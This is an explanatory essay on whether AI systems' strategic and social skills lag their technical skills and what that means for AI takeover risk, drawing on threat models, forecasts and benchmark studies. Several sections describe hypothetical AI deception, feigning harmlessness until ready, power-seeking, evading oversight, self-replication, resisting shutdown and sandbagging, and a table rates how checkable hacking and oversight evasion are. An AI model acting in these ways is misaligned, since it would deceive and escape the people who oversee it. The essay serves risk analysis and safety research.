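# Whether AI's strategic and social competence lags its technical skill, and what that means for takeover risk

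## The argument and its terms

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems irreversibly gain control over decisive resources or institutions, such as armies, power grids or governments, against human wishes. Researchers disagree about how likely a takeover is and how soon one could happen, and part of the disagreement is about which skills it would require. Present AI systems are strongest in fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer within seconds. People who have seized and kept power relied on other abilities, above all choosing plans that paid off years later and winning over others who had plans of their own.

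If AI systems acquire strategic and social skills later than technical ones, they could for a period be better at engineering than any human team but still unable to outmanoeuvre a competent government. The argument for expecting such a period has four premises.

1. A takeover needs strategic competence, meaning skill at choosing and adjusting plans over months or years against other actors who respond. It also needs social competence, meaning skill at understanding and influencing people: persuasion, negotiation, deception, delegation and building coalitions.
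2. These skills resist automatic checking. No program can look at a plan or a speech and report quickly, cheaply and reliably whether it will work.
3. Current training mainly improves what a program can check.
4. Skill gained on checkable tasks transfers poorly, where "transfer" means improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another.

Therefore technical skill will run ahead of the ability to take over.

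The conclusion concerns the order of events. The premises imply that AI would learn politics late, not that it could never learn it. The conclusion depends on all four premises. If skills transfer well, training on code would improve coalition-building even though nobody can grade a coalition. If a takeover needs little strategy, the other three premises could all be true and offer no protection.

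### Takeover and loss of control

Loss of control is a wider category than takeover. It means that people can no longer direct or correct AI systems, whether or not any system planned it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes a stricter wording from the same report, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it.

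A takeover is the active kind of loss of control. A government may also lose control without anyone plotting to take it, if it hands its benefits office and then its tax office to software until no official understands how either works. The four premises don't apply to that kind of drift because it requires no strategist. Usage varies, and Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* uses "loss of control" to mean a takeover.

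The Safety Report, which covers evidence published before December 2025, concluded that present systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. The Singapore document, from August 2026, describes systems that use limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios. It treats this as evidence about component skills, which falls well short of proving that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

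### How a language model acquires its skills

Most of the systems in question are built on large language models. A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine what the program does. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights.

Training starts with pretraining. As The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains, the model receives a stretch of text with the next word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that really came next. Repeating this across an enormous body of text teaches the model a great deal about language and the world people describe, including politics, since the text contains memoirs, debates and histories. But when the text describes a negotiation, the model's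 score at this stage depends only on how well it predicts the words, regardless of who won.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model produces whole answers, each answer receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from people who compare answers and pick the better one. It can also come from an automatic check, such as a unit test for a piece of code or a known answer to an equation, in which case it is called a verifiable reward. This second kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

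Suppose developers give a model an equation they already have the solution to. The model attempts it 64 times, writing out its working each time. Nobody reads the working; a program compares each final answer with the stored one and scores it 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If five attempts match, the update makes the steps in those five more likely and the steps in the other 59 less likely. The process then repeats on many thousands of other problems. In a year-end review quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes this method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), as the major new training stage of 2025. He writes that models trained this way spontaneously developed strategies that look to people like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

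Two tasks show the limits of this method. In the first, a model must fix a bug that makes an online shop charge tax twice whenever a customer changes address. After the model edits the code, the tests supplied with it run for half a minute and fail if the bug is still there. After a failure, the developers restore the original code and the model tries again, a thousand times overnight if necessary.

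In the other case, a bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100 and its sponsors have 46. A model advising them has to suggest whom to approach, what to concede and when to call the vote. The only result is a yes or a no, months later. Each wavering member reacts to what the others have obtained, and nobody can rerun the session with a different concession. Even a win is hard to learn from, since the bill may have passed because of a scandal in the opposing party. This is a hard-to-verify task, meaning that nobody can judge success quickly, cheaply and reliably.

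Barak and Edelman apply the same distinction to human occupations. An engineer or an artist delivers a product that others can evaluate on its own merits, while the head of a company or a country sets a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has been carried out. A reader of their essay replied that science has long programmes too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, but it was far from obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The reply is fair and bears on the argument's premises, because "technical" and "checkable" overlap a good deal but don't mean the same thing. It can take years to find out whether some engineering decisions were right, while the results of some social tasks, such as closing a sale, are known the same day.

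### Jaggedness

Jaggedness is the unevenness of AI ability across tasks, relative to human ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The experimenters described a "jagged technological frontier". *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) repeats an attribution of the related phrase "jagged intelligence" to Karpathy. An essay in The Yale Review points out that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but often does not in AI systems. It gives the example of a school problem about counting kiwis, to which researchers at Apple added the irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Several models of the time did dramatically worse on problems altered in this way.

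These gaps are between nearly identical tasks, such as two arithmetic problems that differ only slightly. The takeover argument depends on a much broader gap, in which AI is better at checkable work as a whole than at strategic and social work as a whole. The narrow gaps are not evidence of the broad one, because a model could fail equally often on oddly worded sums and oddly worded diplomatic notes, and its average in the two fields would then be the same.

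Better evidence for the large slope comes from how specialists now qualify their forecasts. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an April 2026 post about software engineering ("SWE"), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, predicted time horizons of years to decades at a 50% success rate by the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Greenblatt's prediction covered only software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, and he expected the strongest results where the work needs little novel ideation. One researcher's forecast about one field cannot settle much, but this restriction is what we would expect if the third premise were true.

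### Three senses of "lag"

The claim that strategic skill lags technical skill can mean three things, and an argument that establishes one may not establish the others.

- A **level** lag: measured against skilled humans, AI is worse at strategy than at technical work.
- A **rate** lag: AI improves more slowly at strategy.
- An **arrival** lag: AI reaches the strategic level that a takeover would need later than it reaches the technical level that a takeover would need.

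The table shows three invented cases. A score of 100 is the level of a skilled professional, and negotiation represents strategic and social skill generally. The level a takeover requires differs between cases because it depends on the plan and on how well people defend themselves.

| Case | Coding now, yearly gain | Negotiation now, yearly gain | Level a takeover needs (coding / negotiation) | Years to reach it (coding / negotiation) | Lag in negotiation |
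|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120, +20 | 60, +20 | 180 / 80 | 3 / 1 | Level only |
| B | 40, +30 | 90, +10 | 100 / 100 | 2 / 1 | Rate only |
| C | 100, +10 | 100, +10 | 100 / 150 | 0 / 5 | Arrival only |

In case A, the system is a superb programmer but a poor negotiator by human standards, and tests would show a large gap. That gap gives no protection, because the takeover in this case requires very hard engineering and only modest negotiation, so the system's negotiating skill is good enough two years before its engineering is. In case B, negotiation improves at a third of the speed of coding but still reaches the required level first because it started so much higher. In case C, no test could find a gap today, yet this is the only case with a period in which the system is technically ready for a takeover but not socially ready.

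The argument's conclusion is about when AI will have enough strategic and social skill for a takeover. Its third and fourth premises, if true, show only that these skills improve more slowly than technical skill, and most test results measure only the level of a skill. Inferring the timing from either requires knowing how much strategic and social skill a takeover would take, which no experiment has measured. Rates are also hard to compare because points on coding and negotiation tests have no natural common unit, so which skill appears to improve faster can depend on the scale used.

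### Where the argument came from

Barak and Edelman's essay, written before RLVR, is an early version of the argument. They claimed that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive, partly because the training signal in reinforcement learning may fade as the reward moves further into the future. They also argued that over long periods events become too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help either humans or machines, a reason the four premises leave out.

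The version closest to the four premises is Lee (2024), *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, posted in December 2024 on the discussion forum LessWrong. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental work. Lee argues that developers do not understand the systems they build and get results by optimising for outcomes they can measure. The only way to measure long-term wisdom is to let the system decide something, wait years and see whether its goals have advanced. Human judgment was tested this way over hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, and selection for it was strong because bad judgment killed people. Selection for engineering skill was much weaker, since a tribe needs to invent the spear only once and can copy it afterwards. Lee compares human engineering with mental arithmetic. The brain has immense computing power but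 struggles to add two seven-digit numbers, because our ancestors never needed to.

Seth Herd, a commenter on the post, agreed that people may have some advantage in wisdom but rejected Lee's account of where it comes from. He wrote that people become wise more by studying the recorded successes and failures of others than by trying strategies and waiting for the results, and that an AGI can read the same stories, in some respects faster. He added that longer thought can substitute for talent. Lee called this a good point but answered that the stories are a biased sample, since people pass on what is surprising or flattering and leave out the rest. He estimated that someone without much judgment who studied such stories for decades might become at most one standard deviation wiser.

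Neither side offered data, and Lee presented his view as a guess. His evolutionary argument is also incomplete, because selection in small bands of foragers may have produced good judgment about neighbours and predators without producing good judgment about parliaments and central banks. The engineering half of his forecast has held up better than he might have expected. In the same exchange he called the AI of the day equally poor at engineering and at wisdom, which is no longer true for easily checked software. Despite what his title suggests, Lee wrote that poor strategy would not make people safe, because a system able to engineer self-replicating machines might need no more strategic sense than a chatbot has.

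In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems become good only at what they can practise, and that for most activities outside coding, the necessary data will come only from using AI throughout the real economy. Dwarkesh Patel pressed Ryan Greenblatt on the same worry on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*, August 2026). Greenblatt expects skills to transfer fairly well and thinks that AI with strong enough research skills could transform the world even if it were "not that good at playing politics".

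Greenblatt's answer contains both of the main objections to the argument. The transfer objection, against the fourth premise, is that the skills carry over, so training on checkable work will produce capable strategists as a by-product. The other, against the first premise, is that the skills are unnecessary because technical superiority would be enough by itself.

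## The skills a takeover would draw on

No AI system has taken over a country, so researchers can't learn from past cases which skills a takeover needs. They have reasoned instead from how people gain power and from what a machine might do differently. Their lists of skills overlap a good deal, but they disagree on whether a takeover requires strategic and social skill, as the first premise holds, or could succeed by other means.

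### Three lists

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up an early list in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his six "superpowers" and the use an AI would have for each:

- intelligence amplification, to improve its own abilities
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
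- hacking, to steal hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, to create weapons and surveillance
- economic productivity, to earn money for the takeover

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, so being better than the best human hacker would not be enough. But an AI need not start with all six superpowers. One that was very good at AI research might use that skill to build the social skills it lacked. In the scenario Bostrom describes, a system first improves itself, perhaps acquiring every missing superpower on the way. It then makes a long-term plan and pretends to be harmless until it is ready to act openly. Such a takeover does use strategy and deception, as the first premise requires, but the system acquires those skills through its technical skill, so a lag in social skill would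 be temporary.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) worries about AI systems with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

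Strategic awareness, as Carlsmith defines it, does not require strategic competence. A system is strategically aware if it can work out, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and if it uses the answer in its plans. Most adults could do this, but very few could organise a coup. Carlsmith lists political strategy only as one example of a task that gives power, so a system could meet his capability condition by excelling at hacking and engineering instead. He adds that his conditions may include systems too weak to be much of a threat, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

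Carlsmith also discusses what might limit an AI that tried to gain power. He points out that outperforming the best individual workers does not imply outperforming the best human organisations, equipped with the best technology and AI systems of their own. He expects an AI to find automated factories, laboratories and weapons easier to control than ones that need human labour, because it would have to pay, persuade or coerce human workers. If he is right, a takeover needs less social skill as people automate more of the economy and the armed forces.

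The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven capabilities that it ties to loss of control in general. Three concern other people: persuasion, deception and theory of mind (inferring what others believe, want and intend). Another three concern the system's own position: situational awareness (using information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that it is in a test), evading oversight, and making and maintaining copies of itself. The last, "agentic capabilities", includes delegating tasks and achieving long-term goals despite obstacles, which is close to strategic competence.

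According to the Safety Report, a system would have to combine several of these capabilities over long periods in real-world environments. This list supports the first premise better than the other lists do, because carrying out a long series of steps against people who are trying to regain control calls for strategy. Still, the seven items are a selection, and the experts behind the report disagree about which combination, or what level, would be enough.

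*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the definition of loss of control in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The definition lists self-replication, self-improvement, deception and power-seeking among the possible sources of the risk, but not persuasion or coalition-building. These are only examples, so a takeover might still require skills the definition leaves out.

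### Strategically superhuman agents

The fullest statement of the first premise is *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online post that had appeared by February 2025. Its author asks at what point humanity would have "lost the game" to AI agents, and argues that the usual milestones, such as AGI and superintelligence, do not pick out that point. The author proposes a different one, the strategically superhuman agent, which is better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. Among people, the relevant skills belong to world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. They have at least three components:

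1. modelling and predicting the world in some broad domain, especially individual people and groups
2. social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition-building
3. planning and acquiring resources over years, and adjusting the plan as the situation changes

The author claims that AI will pose an existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) no sooner than AI agents match humans at strategy, and probably soon after they do. Most other skills matter less because a strategist can get them from others, for example by paying or persuading someone to solve a Rubik's Cube that it can't solve itself.

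An AI with plenty of money but no political talent could also delegate, by hiring lobbyists and lawyers. It would still have to choose them well and notice if they stopped serving its interests, so money could replace some social skill but probably not all of it.

The post also briefly considers a possible lag. An AI that improved itself through very fast AI research would have to learn almost everything about people "off-policy", meaning here without interacting with live humans during training, and it might not be able to become strategically superhuman that way with realistic resources. The author grants this in principle but does not find it plausible, and so doubts the conclusion that the four premises lead to, despite giving the fullest statement of the first premise.

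One commenter objected that the standard for "superhuman" rises when people have strategically capable AI systems helping them, because an agent must then outperform the best human groups with that help. AI might never meet this rising standard, however powerful it became. If the author instead meant a fixed, everyday standard, the commenter found the conclusion surprising, because it is easy to imagine agents that meet that standard but do no better than people with AI help.

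The author accepted that the standard changes, and gave the example of crowdfunding, which let people coordinate in ways they could not before. The commenter replied that the obvious solution is to keep human groups permanently ahead. The author thought this possible but did not rely on it, since AI agents could adopt many of the same aids. Improvements to people themselves, such as brain-computer interfaces, would be an exception.

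Tests that compare an AI with unaided people may overstate its advantage over opponents who have AI help of their own. Suppose an AI negotiates as well as the best diplomat of 2020, and the foreign ministry it faces has fifty AI advisers of the same quality. The AI is superb compared with an unaided person, but it may have no advantage over the ministry.

Another commenter imagined an agent running on a laptop with little money, and doubted that humanity would have lost anything. The author answered that strategic action depends on the situation, so an agent without the resources to rival the most capable human groups is not strategically superhuman. But if resources are part of the definition, the claim that there is no existential risk before strategically capable agents is nearly true by definition. An AI that seized a country's power grid by hacking alone would count as strategically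 capable because it succeeded, even if it understood nothing about people. To predict when the danger will arrive, we would need a measure of strategic skill that is separate from the power it is supposed to produce.

### Intelligence and power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts being asked to define intelligence. He answered that it is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, physicists have more of it than the most powerful people do, yet they "are not running the world."

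Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, have misled people because their designers isolated and rewarded strategic reasoning. He argues that real power comes more from the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to collaborate. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but a country with many people like him could build a global empire. Patel infers that training AI on coding and similar work is not strongly correlated with gaining power. He does not deny that an AI could seek power, or that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. But he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than a single AI to outthink them.

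This supports only half of the first premise. Patel gives good reasons to doubt that technical brilliance is enough, but they apply to strategic brilliance as well. Other people grant authority, so a superb strategist whom no army obeys has little of it, and someone with no special talent for winning it can still receive it. The Safety Report treats an AI system's access and permissions, such as authorisation to move money or run code, as a separate factor from its capabilities. Officials could grant such permissions without the system having persuaded anyone, as with the benefits office handed over to software.

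Patel's evidence also comes entirely from comparisons between humans. A reader on Patel's site asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, intelligence may strongly affect how much power people gain, even though the most powerful people also differ in charisma, ambition and tolerance for risk. A commenter on another online post, *against intelligence*, argued that a weak relationship between intelligence and power among humans need not hold for a superintelligence far outside the human range.

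Evidence from evolution does little to settle this. Bostrom traces human dominance to a fairly small gain in mental ability over other animals. In a review quoted in the reading-group guide, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that much larger increases in brain size before humans appeared had brought no comparable gain in power. He suggested that a supercomputer might compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse, with a much larger brain but no comparable advantage in power.

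The best reply to Patel's essay came from a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader argued that among humans, the abilities a large project needs are spread across different people, so power goes to whoever can direct the others. A great physicist may be hopeless with people, while a politician with enormous authority may have little idea what physics and technology would let them do with it. An AI trained on the right data could understand both people and technology, and it could run as thousands of cooperating copies.

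The reply is persuasive about collaboration, because a system that can staff a project with its own copies has less need for people's trust. It is weaker on legitimacy, because even ten thousand cooperating copies would have no authority over soldiers, judges or voters, and would have to win that authority or make it irrelevant. The reply also depends on a disputed premise, that a system can be "trained on the right data". According to the argument for a lag, developers don't know how to train a politician's social understanding.

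### Which skills a program can check

The skills on the published lists range from those a program can score within minutes to those nobody can score for years. The table sorts the main ones roughly from easiest to hardest to check. Its entries are judgments rather than measurements.

| Skill | How to check success | When the result arrives | How far luck and other actors blur it |
|---|---|---|---|
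| Hacking | The attacker has access to the machine or does not | Seconds to days | Little on a test network, more against alert defenders |
| Self-replication | A working copy runs on another machine | Minutes to hours | Little, unless someone blocks or removes the copy |
| Technical research | A proof checker, a performance test or a working device | Minutes for code, years for some laboratory work | Little for code, more for experiments |
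| Persuading or deceiving one person | What the person then believes, signs or pays | Minutes, or weeks for a lasting effect | Moderately, though averaging over many people removes much of the luck |
| Evading oversight | Whether the monitors raised an alarm | At once in a test, perhaps never in the field | Moderately, since silence may mean that investigators are watching |
| Making money | The balance of an account | Seconds for a trade, years for a company | A great deal, since markets are noisy and rivals adapt |
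| Building a coalition | Whether the members act together when it matters | Months to years | A great deal, since each member reacts to the others |
| Long-range strategy | Whether the strategist's position has improved | Years | A great deal, and nobody can replay the same years with another plan |

Hacking and much technical research, which are on both Bostrom's and Carlsmith's lists, produce results that are relatively easy to check. The first premise therefore applies to only part of what a takeover would draw on. Some social skills also get quick feedback, since sellers learn the same day whether a pitch has worked. The argument for a lag is much stronger for coalition-building and long-range strategy than for one-to-one persuasion.

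The evidence about dangerous skills shows the same division. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute covers tests for self-replication and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming during an evaluation) as prerequisites for evading human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tracking similar precursors, including autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown. An evaluator can see within hours whether a copy is running or a shutdown command has worked. No comparable test exists for holding an alliance together for three years, so the skills the first premise most depends on have the least direct evidence.

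A defender of the premise can reply that checkable skills do not give an AI power by themselves. In the discussion below the reading-group guide, one reader worried that a trading AI might gather a large share of the world's wealth. Another answered that the world would close its stock markets permanently rather than tolerate such dominance. A program can score every trade, but those scores don't measure how much other people will tolerate. Hacking skill is limited in a similar way, since Carlsmith notes that an AI's attacks must be judged against the defences of their own time. Even a successful break-in may do the AI more harm than good if it exposes the AI as the attacker.

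On this view, AI systems would use their checkable skills to carry out a takeover and rely on strategy to decide when and how far to use them. This is plausible when the two sides are closely matched, because a badly timed move gives the defenders a chance to recover, but less so when the AI systems' technical advantage is so large that timing hardly matters. The first premise therefore holds only if AI systems would have to attempt a takeover without such a large advantage.

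## How checkable tasks produce fast technical progress

Whether AI systems could gain so large a technical advantage depends on how fast they improve at technical work, and recent progress has been fast. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. RLVR is central to that training, so the finding fits the third premise, that current training mainly improves what a program can check. But automatic checks also help a trained model while it works, and much of the recent success on large software projects may come from this help.

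### How a check helps in training and in use

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so the speed of scoring limits how much a model can practise. A developer whose tests run for half a minute can score a million attempts overnight on a thousand machines. If an expert needs an hour to score each attempt, a thousand attempts take about six months of full-time work. Scores must also be accurate, because a check that sometimes passes bad attempts will reinforce bad habits along with good ones. Training also needs some attempts to succeed. If all 64 attempts at an equation fail, they all score 0, and the update has no basis for favouring any of them.

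Checks are still useful after training, when the model's weights no longer change. Suppose a user asks for a program that compresses files. The model can first write tests that compress a file, restore it and compare the result with the original. It then drafts the program, runs the tests, fixes the code where they fail and runs them again. It can repeat this for days. A bad early decision rarely ruins the project, because a test will probably expose it.

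Tests can make a model much more likely to complete a long task correctly, even if it gets no better at any single step. If a project has 200 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it has about a 13% chance of finishing without an error. If tests catch 95% of the errors and the model repairs every error they catch, the chance of an error-free result rises to about 90%. In a negotiation of 200 messages, the model would have no test to detect that one of them had given offence.

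### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research, which forecast horizons of years to decades on easily checked software, rests on both kinds of help. He sorts tasks into three levels. With an invented example for each, they are:

1. tasks that the model can cheaply check for itself as it works, such as rebuilding a program whose output it can compare with the original's
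2. tasks that developers can readily check in training but the model can't easily check for itself, such as predicting a laboratory measurement that only the developers have
3. tasks that are harder for anyone to check, such as choosing a research direction

Greenblatt thinks performance drops much more between levels 1 and 2, when a model can no longer check its own work, than between levels 2 and 3, when its developers couldn't check that kind of work either. This counts against the third premise, which blames training for AI's weakness at uncheckable tasks. But there is still reason to expect a lag, because even if developers found a good way to train a political strategist, it would have no test suite to run once it started advising a real party.

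He estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas than on the standard test suite of METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. He had expected a factor of about 4, and he considers a factor well above 100 plausible. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, he thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. If both estimates are right, the horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on AI companies' ordinary work.

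These are one researcher's estimates, and the comparison with METR's suite is uncertain because the suite contains few long tasks. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, someone from METR agreed that this was a real problem.

Part of Greenblatt's evidence comes from giving AI systems two software tasks that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years, along with an hour or two of written guidance. By his estimate, they completed 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result matched or nearly matched a commercial product in some respects, but had bugs and missing features. The other looked impressive, but also mostly worse than the best free alternative. The systems often prioritized poorly and stopped too early, and he had to remind them to continue. He did not reveal what the tasks were, so nobody else can check these judgments.

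Epoch AI and METR have since published a more open test of similar work, *MirrorCode*, in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. According to Epoch AI, the model can run the original with any input, read its documentation and test its own version against sample cases any number of times. The final score also includes hidden tests, about 34% of the total, so memorising the sample answers is not enough.

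Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions of the toolkit passed all but one of 2,001 tests. The same model had the top score, 56%, in the results The Decoder reported, but every model failed on the most complex programs. The models may also have seen some of the original code in pretraining. Epoch AI does not think memorization explains most of the results, because models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they seemed to have memorized.

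A reader of the Redwood Research post attributed AI's success on the largest tasks mainly to how easily they can be split up, and less to training on checkable work. He argued that a large team could rebuild a program even if each person stayed only a few days and knew little about the whole, because each could pick a failing test, see how the original program behaves and fix that one case. He suggested measuring a task by how long each person would need to stay, which might be a few days or a week for projects that take one person months or years.

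Greenblatt broadly agreed, but replied that AI able to do a week's work at a time could still have a large effect if developers used enough of it. The objection matters for the takeover argument because few political plans can be split into short, separate tasks. Someone who joins a coalition negotiation for two days can't satisfy one unhappy member without affecting the others.

### Taste and judgment

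Greenblatt reports much weaker results on tasks that depend on "taste" and "judgment", by which he means making good decisions when the right choice isn't straightforward. On a difficult AI research task, his system made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It was poor at finding ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. Bad judgment was also the biggest obstacle when he tried to automate safety research, though he could often compensate by having the system do far more work than a person with better judgment would need to do.

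He thinks taste is improving substantially more slowly than general ability to carry out tasks. One explanation he offers is that taste comes mostly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the particular field, and does not currently transfer well between fields. He estimates that pretraining improves perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, judgment improves more slowly wherever developers have not trained it directly. But he also expected unusually fast pretraining progress in 2026, which could remove these obstacles quickly. His explanation is a conjecture, and he did not measure taste in successive models.

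### What reviewers find that tests miss

A program can pass its tests and still be poor. One demonstration that impressed Greenblatt was a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. Another reader of the Redwood Research post objected that it was more than 100,000 times slower than a real compiler. A test that checks only whether the output is correct would not reveal this defect.

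In August 2025 METR compared automatic scoring with human review of the same work. It chose 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken people 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the human-written tests, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none was ready for use.

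Four of those 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original task took. The sample was small, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers.

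METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger comparison, with actual maintainers as reviewers. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real software problems with automatic tests, and PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing who or what wrote them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore scored each model as a percentage of the human result, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%.

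On average, the maintainers' scores were 24 points lower than the automatic ones. They also rose more slowly from older to newer models, but the table shows that this difference depends heavily on which models and projects the analysis includes. The figures after "±" are standard errors, and a difference smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Changes included | How far maintainers' scores fell below automatic ones (points) | How much more slowly they rose (points a year) |
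|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 ± 2.7 | 9.6 ± 5.5 |
| All five models, without the human adjustment | 34.9 ± 2.2 | 15.5 ± 4.6 |
| Only models that led the field when released | 20.6 ± 3.0 | 4.1 ± 12.1 |
| Only the Sphinx project | 23.3 ± 4.1 | 21.4 ± 7.6 |
| Only the scikit-learn project | 18.3 ± 4.6 | −12.1 ± 10.0 |

The level lag appears in every row. The evidence for a rate lag is much weaker. The rate lag shrinks to almost nothing among leading models, and in scikit-learn the maintainers' scores seem to have risen faster than the automatic ones. METR suggested in an earlier study that AI might be improving at the softer parts of software work about as fast as at the core, while remaining worse at them.

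Even the gap in level may be a poor measure of what the models could do. They had one attempt at each problem, while human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults and does not claim that the gap is a fundamental limit. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

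### Whether judgment is improving

Pass-or-fail grading can hide steady improvement. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, spanning three years, to reproduce a 2018 study in which two programs debate which digit an image shows by revealing a few pixels to a third program, which acts as judge. The researcher gave each model three attempts and graded them against 14 requirements. The number of requirements the models met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Some of the later failures were caused by a single missing minus sign, which made the debating programs cooperate instead of compete.

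The researcher also argued that in 2023 the task would have looked impossible to train on, because the attempts were so bad that a check could hardly have told them apart. Tasks that look unverifiable today might likewise become trainable once models produce partly successful attempts, which is a good reason not to treat "hard to verify" as permanent. Still, reproducing a published study is mostly programming towards a known answer, so the experiment can't show that models are getting better at decisions with no known answer.

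*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to judgment by showing models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which one experienced researchers had preferred. The benchmark has 92 pairs, and other researchers agree with its answers about 77% of the time. Among 19 models released between October 2025 and August 2026, the best was Anthropic's Fable 5, which scored 60%. None of the others did clearly better than guessing. Later models, including Anthropic's Opus 5, scored no higher.

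This is the best evidence here that AI judgment is well below the human level, but it is weaker evidence about the rate of progress. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a guesser's score by about ten points in either direction, so the benchmark could easily have missed an improvement from 50% to 57% during the year. Baig and colleagues also found that Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on each answer, which suggests that its judgment depends partly on how long it thinks.

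*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (2026) used a different method and found a similar lack of clear progress. It gave models the main finding of a safety paper, hid the follow-up experiments and let each model make up to 64 guesses at what they were. The smaller Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat Fable 5 on all four papers tested, but the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. A commenter worried that the sample was tiny and that the test might not have drawn out the models' full ability. The test would also count a sensible experiment as a miss if the original researchers never ran it.

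### Why software and research are imperfect stand-ins for politics

These studies cover work that is hard to verify in different ways. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares the usual division of tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. A reader of that post expects AI to take over hard-to-verify tasks much sooner when the only difficulty is the resources needed to check them.

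The code changes in METR's maintainer study are hard for a program to judge but fairly easy for an expert. The human versions averaged about 17 lines, and a maintainer can read one and say what is wrong with it. Research proposals are harder to judge. The researchers who supplied judgments for TASTE at first agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion raised agreement to 68% among judgments they felt sure of. Political plans are harder still to judge, because opponents change their behaviour in response and nobody can go back and try another plan.

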